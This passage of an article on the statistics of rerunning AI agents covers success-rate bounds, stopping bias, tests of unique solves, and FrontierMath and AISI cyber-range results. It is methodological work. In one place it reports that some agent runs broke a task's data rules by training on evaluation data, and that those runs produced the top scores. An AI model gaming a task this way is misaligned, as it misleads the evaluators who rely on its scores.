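For p₀ = 0.9, this gives 2.996/0.105 = 28.4, which rounds up to 29 runs. The test is slightly less strict than the two-sided intervals above because it is one-sided, with the whole 5 percent at the lower end.

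| To rule out a success rate of | Passes needed, with no failure | Runs needed, if one may fail | Chance that a method with p = 95% passes every run | The same for p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 5 | 8 | 77% | 95% |
| 80% or less | 14 | 22 | 49% | 87% |
| 90% or less | 29 | 46 | 23% | 75% |
| 95% or less | 59 | 93 | 5% | 55% |
| 99% or less | 299 | 473 | under 0.1% | 5% |

Five fresh passes in a row are enough to give evidence that an agent solves the problem more than half the time. Showing very high reliability takes many more runs, and a good agent can easily fail the test. An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has less than one chance in four of passing all 29 runs needed to show that it beats 90 percent. Allowing one failure makes the test easier to pass but requires more runs, and the choice has to be made before the first run. Someone who plans 29 runs, sees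 one failure and then extends the series to 46 gives the agent a second chance to pass. If the agent's true success rate is 90 percent, this raises the probability of falsely claiming that it beats 90 percent from 4.7 to 7.2 percent.

### When no rerun passes

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the success rate p when every rerun fails. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large (the *rule of three*). After 10 failures, the limit is 26 percent (the rule of three gives 30 percent). After 100 failures, it is 3 percent, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 failures.

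*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials. In its example, up to 31 percent of patients on a cancer drug suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can be 90 percent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 percent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such a result that a treatment is harmless.

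A similar mistake is possible with language models. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning, treats a problem as beyond a model's ability if the model's success rate is below 2.3 percent, a threshold taken from the rule of three for 128 failed samples. But a model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 128 samples 28 percent of the time, and would probably solve the problem in a few hundred more.

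### Epoch AI's 132 runs without a pass

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested whether a model would solve most of a benchmark given enough attempts. It had GPT-5 make 32 attempts at each of the 290 private problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, which are easier than Tier 4. The share of problems solved at least once in N attempts, called pass@N, grew more and more slowly as N increased.

| Runs (N) | Problems solved at least once | pass@N | Gain from doubling N, in percentage points |
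|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of attempts added about one percentage point less than the one before, so Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50 percent. To check this, it randomly chose ten problems that neither these runs nor any earlier run of another model had solved. GPT-5 attempted the problems another 100 times each, for a total of 132 each, and solved none of them.

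A problem was eligible only if the first 32 attempts at it had failed, so only the last 100 attempts at each of the ten problems can be used to estimate the success rate. All 1,000 of those attempts failed. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 3 percent for each problem and about 0.3 percent for the average across all ten.

Neither result can distinguish p = 0 from a small p. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, and the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. The probability that it fails 132 times in a row is 0.88. Epoch AI would still call such a problem "within reach".

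The flattening curve may also hide problems that the model can solve, but only rarely. A problem with p = 0.1 percent has only a 3 percent chance of being solved in 32 runs, so 30 such problems would add about one solution to the 134. With 1,000 runs, the model would solve about 19 of them. Epoch AI acknowledges that the curve might keep rising very slowly without limit.

Faulty problems may explain some of the failures. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems, far below the 42 percent that its June 2026 update addressed. The experiment is best read as a measurement of one 2025 model on the benchmark as it then stood. It also shows how many more failures would be needed to say that a rival method "cannot solve" an instance it has already failed.

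### When to stop

People often rerun an agent until it succeeds and then stop. If the first success comes on run N, the obvious estimate of the success rate p is 1/N, which is too high on average. Its average value is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), or 26 percent when the true rate is 10 percent and 4.7 percent when the true rate is 1 percent. This happens because an early success ends the series before failures can offset it. When p is 10 percent, one series in ten stops after a single run, with an estimate of 100 percent. One remedy is to continue until the second success, on run N, and leave that run out of the count, which gives an estimate of 1/(N − 1) that is right on average.

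A claim of reliability has the same weakness. Five passes in five planned runs would be good evidence against p = 50 percent, since an agent with that success rate would pass all five only 3 percent of the time. But if the researcher keeps running the agent until it passes five times in a row, for up to 20 runs, an agent with p = 50 percent will get that streak 25 percent of the time.

Some methods do allow a researcher to look at the results after every run. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, built so that the chance that any of them ever misses the true rate is at most 5 percent. The researcher can therefore stop at any point. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to end a long benchmark early, once the score is accurate enough. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple version, in which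 the interval after n runs is the observed rate plus or minus

√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

One way to allow for stopping at any time is to divide the permitted 5 percent error among all possible stopping points. This makes the interval wide in short series. After ten runs it is plus or minus 66 percentage points, too wide to be useful, and after 100 it is plus or minus 26. By comparison, a Wilson interval from 100 runs planned in advance, half of them passes, is plus or minus 10. More elaborate confidence sequences give narrower intervals than dividing the error this way.

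A *sequential probability ratio test* needs fewer runs but only shows which of two success rates, chosen in advance, fits the results better. The test keeps a running total of how strongly the results favor one rate over the other. If the rates are 10 and 50 percent, with a 5 percent risk of error either way, each pass adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the total and each failure subtracts ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59. The researcher stops and accepts the higher rate when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, or the lower rate when it reaches −2.94. Two initial passes are enough to accept 50 percent, and six initial failures are enough to accept 10 percent. The standard approximation gives an average of about five runs if p is 50 percent and seven if p is 10 percent, though the true averages are slightly higher. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 13. The total must exclude the discovery run, which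 would put the test more than halfway to accepting 50 percent before it began.

*AgentAssay* (2026) adapts this test to agents and also offers a version with a fixed number of runs. In that version, an agent passes if the whole Wilson interval for its success rate is at or above a required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive". With a required rate of 85 percent, 45 successes in 50 runs and 90 in 100 are inconclusive, while 180 in 200 are just enough to pass. This holds only if the 200 runs were planned, because checking after 50, 100 and 200 runs and stopping as soon as the agent passes would again raise the risk of a false pass.

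### One pass in eleven

GPT-5.4 solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem by Bartosz Naskręcki in one of ten extra runs. Epoch AI had chosen ten runs in advance to measure pass@10 on the whole tier, so it did not stop at the success. Including the original run, which failed, the model passed once in 11 runs, giving a Wilson interval of about 2 to 38 percent for its success rate.

That interval is calculated as if the problem had been chosen in advance, but it stood out because of the pass. After these runs, Epoch AI counted 20 of the 48 problems as solved at least once by some model, which suggests that 29 were unsolved before this success. If GPT-5.4 had a success rate of only 0.5 percent on each of the 29, ten runs on each would have solved at least one with probability 0.77. That problem would have one pass in 11, or 9 percent, which is 18 times its true rate.

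Leaving out the discovery run gives no passes in ten, and an upper limit of 26 percent. This biases the estimate downward instead, because any run made before the first pass has to be a failure, so the ten failures are not equivalent to ten fresh reruns. The existing runs make a high success rate unlikely, but a lower limit that accounts for the selection would require a new series of runs on this one problem.

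The failed attempts provide some further evidence. *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, a report Naskręcki generated with Claude Code, divides the official solution into seven steps. Each attempt gets one point for each step it found in full and half a point for each step it found in part.

| What the run submitted | Scores out of 7 | Correct answers |
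|---|---|---|
| A program to compute the answer | 2.5, 3, 3, 4, 4.5, 7 | 1 (the run that scored 7) |
| A guess extrapolated from small cases | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.5, 2.5 | 0 |

The perfect score is evidence that the pass was genuine, because it means the run worked through the problem. A correct guess was unlikely anyway, since the answer is a large integer. The three runs that guessed all gave answers 6.4 to 6.8 percent too high.

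None of the failed runs came close to passing. The best scored 4.5, and the average of the ten was 2.2. If several had scored 6.5 and failed only because of arithmetic slips, we could reasonably expect more passes soon. Only the successful run completed the last step, which uses a symmetry to simplify the calculation. These results make a success rate near the top of the interval less plausible, but there is no sound way to turn the scores into a number. Perhaps the rest of the solution follows easily from one rare insight. In that case, p is roughly the probability of having that insight, and the other runs' scores have little to do with it.

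The scores also measure how closely a run followed the official solution, so a run that came close to the answer by another route would get a low score. Runs that wrote a program scored higher, and Naskręcki suggests that this is because writing a program forces the model to reason more rigorously. It may equally be that only the runs that had got further had anything to program. The model also didn't identify which of its answers was right, and the successful run's output described its result as "our best guess".

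### Fifty-two runs of one task

A graded score contains more information than a pass or a failure, but measuring a method's performance on one task may still take many runs. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay experiment, an average of three runs has a standard error of 0.006, while the best and worst pairings of agent and model differ by only 0.0095. Averaging all 52 runs of a pairing cuts the error to 0.0015. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three-run averages, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of the possible draws. They estimated that detecting the differences they saw between such agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each. With pass/fail results, 52 runs of a method that succeeds half the time would still leave an interval of plus or minus 13 percentage points around its estimated success rate.

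Repeating a task is much more useful for getting a good result than for measuring the agent. Taking the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the typical score by 0.0081, which is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

The experiment also shows that reruns need the same audit as the discovery run, because anyone who counts high scores without reading the code can mistake rule-breaking for ability. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

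The formulas above assume that the runs are independent and share the same p. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used models hosted by outside companies, which can change the software or the load on their servers at any time. If such a change affects all the reruns made on one afternoon, ten reruns contain less information than ten independent runs would. Spreading the reruns over several days reduces this risk.

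### Estimating very low rates from milestones

Plain reruns are impractical for success rates far below 1 percent. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed a shortcut for testing whether agents can carry out dangerous tasks. They divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. For each milestone, they start the agent several times from a prepared state in which the earlier milestones are complete. They then multiply the success rates at the milestones to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

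Suppose a task has two milestones, each with a success rate of 10 percent, so p is 1 percent. The estimate from 100 complete runs has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, as large as p. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the standard deviation falls to 0.43 points. This need not take more computation, because each attempt covers only part of the task.

The gain is larger when every attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a task from the original study with four milestones, on which two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten attempts at every milestone. If these had been 40 failures at the complete task, the upper limit on p at 97.5 percent confidence would be 8.8 percent. With the 40 failures spread evenly over four milestones, the limit is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

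That tiny figure applies to one complete attempt, and the risk from repeated attempts depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual milestones the agent could make before the evidence no longer showed that its chance of finishing the task was below 1 percent. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has reached.

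The milestone method assumes, without testing it, that the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach by itself and that there is no other route to the goal. An agent can fix three bugs in a program in any order, for instance, so a fixed sequence of milestones misses most of the ways to succeed. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) found that the method reduces the variance of the estimate but underestimates the true success rate on many realistic tasks.

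They found that a related method underestimates the success rate even more. In this method, a human expert chooses the agent's next action from several that the model suggests, and the estimate is lowered according to how much the expert helped. Even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion, the method halves the estimate each time, so ten trivial steps reduce it about a thousandfold.

Success at different milestones may also have a common cause. Suppose that 10 percent of the time the agent finds the right approach and passes both milestones, and otherwise it fails both. Multiplying the two milestones' success rates of 10 percent gives 1 percent, but the true rate for the whole task is 10 percent. Naskręcki's problem shows how large this error can be when the shares come from complete runs, without prepared states. In his table, 5, 7, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 1 of the 11 runs completed the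 seven steps, respectively. Multiplying those shares gives a success rate of about 1 in 93,000, although the model solved the problem once in 11 attempts.

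## Comparing fairly with the methods that failed

Rerunning the successful method shows how often it solves the problem. But "only our method solved it" is also a claim about the other methods, and a single failure is weak evidence about any of them. To test the claim, we need to know how often only one method would succeed by luck alone, and then rerun every method under the same conditions.

### How many unique solves luck produces

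When exactly one method passes an instance, that method has a *unique solve*. Suppose M equally good methods each make one run on each of N instances, always with success rate p. A given method gets a unique solve if it passes, which has probability p, and the other M − 1 methods all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^(M−1). Over the whole benchmark, each method can expect

N × p × (1 − p)^(M−1)

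unique solves. With 50 instances, five methods and p = 5 percent, that is 50 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about two for each method and ten in all.

| Success rate p | Expected unique solves per method | Expected for all five methods | Chance that a given method has at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 5% | 2.0 | 10.2 | 87% |
| 20% | 4.1 | 20.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 7.8 | 80% |
| 90% | under 0.01 | 0.02 | under 1% |

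The number is highest at p = 1/M, where on average one method passes each instance. With five methods, that p is 20 percent, a plausible score on a set of hard problems.

The formula assumes that every instance has the same p. If all five methods always solve the same 5 percent of the instances and never solve the rest, their scores are also 5 percent, but there are no unique solves. So we can't work out from average scores how many unique solves to expect from luck. We need success rates on individual instances, which only repeated runs can provide.

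Epoch AI's repeated GPT-5 runs on FrontierMath show the effect in real data. The second run solved 16 problems that the first did not, although both used the same method. Someone who labelled the runs as different methods could have reported 16 problems that only the second method solved.

### Testing a difference on one instance

Fisher's exact test compares two methods on a single instance. Suppose the new method passes a of its n runs and a rival passes b of its m runs. If the two have the same success rate, the a + b passes are equally likely to fall on any of the n + m runs. The probability that exactly a of them fall to the new method is

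C(n, a) × C(m, b) / C(n + m, a + b)

The one-sided *p-value* is the sum of this probability over the observed result and every result that favors the new method more. It is the chance that two equally good methods would produce a result at least this lopsided in the new method's favor, and it is different from the success rate p. Researchers usually ask for a p-value of 0.05 or less. A two-sided p-value also counts results at least as lopsided in the rival's favor. When both methods have the same number of runs, the two-sided value is twice the one-sided value, up to a maximum of 1.

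If one method passes its only run and another fails all m of its runs, the one-sided p-value is 1/(m + 1). If four rivals failed once each and we treat them as a single group, the p-value is 0.20. Reaching 0.05 would take 19 failures. These p-values apply only to an instance chosen in advance. In the example with p = 5 percent, a given method had an 87 percent chance of at least one lone pass somewhere in the benchmark.

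When a problem is chosen because only one method solved it, the original runs make that method look better than it is and the others look worse. A fair comparison leaves out all of those runs and tests every method on the problem again.

| Fresh reruns passed by the new method | By the rival | One-sided p-value | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
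| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.016 | 0.033 |

If one method passes a times and its rival never passes in the same number of runs, the one-sided p-value is at most (1/2)ᵃ. This is because, if the methods were equally good, each pass would have been at least as likely to go to the rival. Five passes against none are therefore enough for the 0.05 threshold, however many runs each method had. Four passes are enough with ten runs each but not with 20, where the p-value is 0.053.

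Ten runs per method can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the new method succeeds 30 percent of the time and the rival can't solve the problem at all. The new method needs at least four passes in ten runs to reach the threshold, and it has only a 35 percent chance of getting them. The chance of detecting the difference rises to 76 percent with 20 runs each and 97 percent with 30. A result such as 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 therefore doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

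To claim that *only* the new method solves the problem, we need a convincing comparison with each rival separately. Pooling the rivals' failures isn't enough. Three passes in three runs against 12 failures by four rivals give a p-value of 0.002. That is good evidence that the five methods don't all share one success rate, but it doesn't show that the new method beats the best of the others. A rival that failed three times could still have a success rate as high as 63 percent. Anyone who reruns ten outliers and reports the most impressive one also needs to correct for having run ten tests.

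### What single runs get wrong

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of small language models, gives some idea of how often one-run comparisons mislead. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark ten times, at temperature 0.7.

Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index to decide whether a model had really changed on a particular question. Clinical psychologists use the index to check whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain. Here, the index is the change in the share of correct answers divided by an estimate of that change's standard error. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if the result was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

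For the Llama pair, he compared these verdicts with the usual practice of asking each version once at temperature 0. The single answers suggested a change on 329 questions, but on 83 of those, or 25 percent, the ten samples showed no reliable change. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions with a reliable change, or 42 percent. They can miss a change because both single answers may be wrong even when the success rate rises from, say, 10 to 40 percent. The 25 percent is a share of the questions that single answers flagged, although the abstract describes it as a share of the unchanged questions. Single answers wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the roughly 1,570 unchanged questions.

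Llama's average score rose by only 1.6 percentage points, but that was the net result of many gains and losses. By Cacioli's index, the newer version was reliably better on 11.0 percent of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3 percent. A paper that listed only the problems the new version had learned to solve would omit nearly as many losses. A fair account of unique solves should therefore also list the problems that only the competing methods solved.

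The index probably counts too many changes as reliable. It uses one standard error for all questions in a pair, although both Llama versions were always right or always wrong on about half of them. Those questions show no variation between runs, so they lower the estimate. For the Llama pair the estimate is 0.085, so a change of 0.167 counts as reliable, and two extra correct answers in ten are enough. Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.47 for 2 of 10 against 0 of 10. For a question that both versions get right half the time, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.22, more than twice the estimate. A stricter test would probably accept fewer of the changes that single answers flagged, so the true share of false alarms may be above 25 percent.

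Cacioli argues that the index is conservative because estimating the error separately for easy and hard questions produced a larger number of reliable changes. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for questions of medium difficulty. *Beyond the Mean* also gives two totals for the Llama questions that changed reliably, 426 and 591, and the 42 percent is based on the smaller one. The comparison with single answers mixes two temperatures, which may explain some of the disagreement. The models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for large models working on long tasks.

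### Equal numbers of runs

Suppose again that five equally good methods attempt 50 instances, and each run has probability p = 5 percent of solving an instance. The new method gets ten runs per instance, and an instance counts as solved if any run passes, while each rival gets one run. The new method then averages 50 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰) × 0.95⁴, or about 16 unique solves, while each rival averages 1.3. A developer who reruns the new method while debugging it and keeps the successes can create this imbalance without meaning to.

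One safeguard is to require more than one successful run. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave each model five runs per task and counted a task as "unlocked" only if at least two succeeded, a rule meant to exclude lucky one-off successes. A method with a 5 percent chance of success on each run would meet this standard 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent if one success were enough.

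The rule doesn't remove luck altogether. With five equal methods and 50 instances at p = 5 percent, we would still expect about five instances that only one method unlocks. The rule also misses real ability, since a method with a success rate of 30 percent gets fewer than two passes in five runs more than half the time.

### Equal token budgets

A method can also fail because it runs out of tokens. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open-weight models on three benchmarks with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens per answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 62.4 percent and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6 percent with a limit of 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS 20B led the four models with 92.3 percent, and Llama ranked below second.

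Much of this comes from answers being cut off. On the science benchmark GPQA, even the largest token limit cut off 59.7 percent of Qwen 3 32B's answers but only 0.5 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's. On the competition problems in MATH-500, GPT-OSS had the best overall score at that limit, but Qwen did best on the problems that all four models finished. An unfinished answer shows that a method couldn't solve the problem within the limit, but not whether it could have solved it with more tokens.

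Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that raising the limit sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Counting only finished answers, this happened to Llama 3 8B on 19 percent of the GPQA questions. They attribute it to overthinking, but random variation between runs may be the better explanation. They asked each question once per limit at temperature 0, assuming that the output would be deterministic. If it had been, and the limit only cut off the text, an answer finished under one limit would have stayed the same under every higher one. The changes suggest that the models were giving different answers to the same prompt, which can happen even at temperature 0.

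The effect of a larger token budget depends on the benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 with budgets of up to 30 million tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved the average score on 12 FrontierMath problems by 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-bench Pro, raising it from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

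Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. If both models get the same budget but it is too small, the comparison may hide a real difference, because both run out of tokens on a problem that only one could solve with more. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range.

The rules for submitting answers should match too. In the same study, some models could keep submitting answers until one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised the score by 25.2 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. If only one method received this feedback, we could learn very little about the methods themselves by comparing their scores.

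### Equal tools

In October 2025, Epoch AI combined its 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 other runs on the same 290 FrontierMath problems. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 problems at least once. Of those, 25 were solved by only one group of runs.

| Group of runs | Runs | Problems solved at least once | Solved by no other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
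| Various models from Epoch AI's public results | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

Luck can't plausibly explain the 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved. If all 127 runs had been equally good and a single run had solved each of the 25 problems, we would expect ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs to have solved about three of the 25 and GPT-5's 32 runs about six. ChatGPT Agent wasn't generally stronger either, since one of its runs solved 80 problems, while one GPT-5 run solved 85.

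Epoch AI's explanation is that only ChatGPT Agent had web search. Some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure published results, which are easier to find with a search tool. This is plausible, but Epoch AI had not yet tested it by giving GPT-5 the same tool. OpenAI also ran the ChatGPT Agent evaluation itself, while Epoch AI ran GPT-5's. The 14 problems are good evidence that ChatGPT Agent with web search could solve problems the other systems could not, but much weaker evidence that its underlying model was better.

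GPT-5's single unique solve may also understate its ability. The 52 runs from Epoch AI's public results probably included GPT-5, and a problem that it solved in both groups would not count as unique to either. Adding a closely related method to a comparison reduces the original method's unique solves without making the original method worse.

In another comparison, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on FrontierMath Tier 4 with the same tools. It used their web apps, with a simple prompt, web search and a tool for running code. GPT-5 Pro beat Deep Think by one problem, which Epoch AI noted was not a statistically significant lead. This was the first of the two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved a problem that no other model had solved. The second run used Epoch AI's own scaffold, which apparently had no web search at the time.

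The second success is more informative than the first because Epoch AI reran every problem, not just this one, so it counts as one fresh attempt. The scaffold was also different, which suggests that the model didn't need a web search to solve the problem. Deep Think and Grok had no such rerun. Even if we count their original failures, one pass against two failures gives a p-value of 0.33. We therefore have fairly good evidence that GPT-5 Pro could solve this problem, but very weak evidence that they could not.

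### A cyber range first completed by one model

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

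Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, also had ten attempts with the same limit of 100 million tokens, and never finished. Comparing 3 successes in 10 attempts with 0 in 10 gives a one-sided p-value of 0.105. GPT-5.4 also failed all ten of its attempts, and pooling its results with those of Opus 4.6 lowers the p-value to 0.03. Four other models had only five attempts each at the full limit. Their failures are weaker evidence, because a model with a 30 percent success rate would fail all five attempts 17 percent of the time.

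The number of completed steps is more informative because it also distinguishes between failed attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. How convincing this is depends on how much the attempts varied. If the standard deviation was five steps, the gap of six is 2.7 standard errors and unlikely to be luck. If it was eight steps, the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. The steps also form a chain and vary in difficulty. One hard step can stop many attempts at the same point, so a model that gets past it may gain several steps at once.

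Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview was no longer the only model to have completed the range. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second, succeeding in two of ten attempts. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later gave GPT-5.5's figure as three of ten, the same as Mythos Preview's original result.

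By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in six of ten attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* contrasted this with "only 3 out of 10" for the earlier version. The two-sided p-value for 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 is 0.37, so two equally good versions would often differ this much by chance. If the success rates stayed the same, the p-value would be 0.11 with 20 attempts per version and 0.037 with 30.

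AISI cited the newer version as an example of a notable jump in capability without a new model release. AISI also had evidence from a second range, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in three of ten attempts and no model had completed before. The two results together are more convincing than either alone, but the increase from three completions to six on one range doesn't establish the jump by itself.

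The AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about comparisons based on so few ranges. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models over ten runs with the same limit of 100 million tokens. AISI still treated the results as weaker evidence than those from its set of 70 shorter tasks.

The results on a harder range, Zero Energy, are much harder to explain by luck. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The counts in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) are 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, the p-value for GPT-6.2 Astra against Sol would be 0.002.

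GPT-6 Astra's count leaves out a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. Excluding such runs is reasonable if the evaluators apply the same rule to every model. Counting this one as a failure would hardly change the result, because 11 of 12 against 0 of 3 still gives a p-value of 0.009. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, which made the range easier than planned. That doesn't bias the comparison as long as every model had the same access.

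The difference between the Astra models and Sol is therefore almost certainly real under the conditions of the test. But AISI noted that Sol might have solved the range with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

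## How many problems a claim about a kind of task needs

The two Astra models beat GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, which is one simulated network. Most readers will want to know whether they are also better at attacking other networks of this kind. More runs on Zero Energy can't show that, because it depends on how the models perform on the other networks.

### Why reruns can't replace instances

Suppose an evaluator draws n instances at random from all problems of some kind and runs a method K times on each. If the evaluator repeated the whole experiment with new instances, the average score would vary, with variance

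Var(p)/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nK)

Here p is the method's success rate on a randomly drawn instance, Var(p) is the variance of that rate across instances, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average of p(1 − p). The first term is the question noise and the second is the run noise. Raising K shrinks only the second term, so with a single instance the variance never falls below Var(p), however many reruns there are. If a method always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its average is 50 percent, but its score on one instance is either 0 or 100 percent no matter how often it is rerun. Var(p) also can't be estimated from one instance, so the evaluator can't tell how uncertain the score is.

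METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives figures from which we can estimate both terms. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If we assume p = 0.5 for the mixed tasks, the average success rate is 50 percent, Var(p) is 1/6 and E[p(1 − p)] is 1/12. An evaluator who can afford 120 runs could divide them in several ways:

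| Instances | Runs per instance | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 41 points |
| 10 | 12 | 13 points |
| 20 | 6 | 9.5 points |
| 40 | 3 | 7.0 points |
| 120 | 1 | 4.6 points |

With 20 instances, the error is 11 points after one run of each and would still be 9.1 points after a million runs of each. With 40 instances and one run of each, it is 7.9 points.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use the same formula and also advise spreading a fixed number of runs over as many instances as possible. In their example, 100 instances with four runs each have a 68 percent lower standard error than ten instances with 40 runs each. They assume that question noise is five times as large as run noise, a higher ratio than any they measured. If the two were equal, the reduction would still be 65 percent.

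Reruns are the better purchase when new instances are expensive. If writing and checking an instance costs C times as much as one run, the most economical number of runs per instance is

√(C × E[p(1 − p)] / Var(p))

In the GPT-5 example, run noise is half the question noise. The best plan is five runs per task if a new task costs as much as 50 runs, and one run per task if it costs as much as two. Reruns also make sense when the benchmark has no more instances, or when the claim is only about the instances already in it.

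The benefit of reruns also depends on the model. Mustahsan and colleagues ran two models 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test of research and tool use. GPT-4o averaged 6.6 percent, and about 70 percent of its variance was run noise. GPT-5 averaged 44.2 percent, and 37 percent of its variance was run noise. Based on these figures, running each question 64 times instead of once would cut the standard error from 4.9 to 2.7 points for GPT-4o, but only from 9.7 to 7.8 for GPT-5.

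A common error is to count every run as a new instance. Mustahsan and colleagues, for example, give a formula for the standard error that divides by the total number of runs. For GPT-5 on the 26 questions, it gives a standard error of 1.2 points instead of 7.8. An evaluator could make that figure as small as desired by rerunning the same 26 questions.

Estimating Var(p) from data also requires removing run noise. If a method passes 40 percent of its runs on one instance and 60 percent on another, part of the gap is run noise. With K runs per instance, the correction is to take the variance of the observed pass shares and subtract the average of share × (1 − share), divided by K − 1. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Wang found that skipping this step with five runs per question made the estimated question noise in a comparison of two models wrong by about 70 percent, even with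 2,000 questions. With only one run per instance, K − 1 is zero and run noise cannot be separated from question noise.

### What pairing and averaging save

In a *paired* comparison, two methods attempt the same instances. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so much of the question noise cancels in the difference. Pairing does not reduce run noise, because the random variation in one method's runs is independent of the other's.

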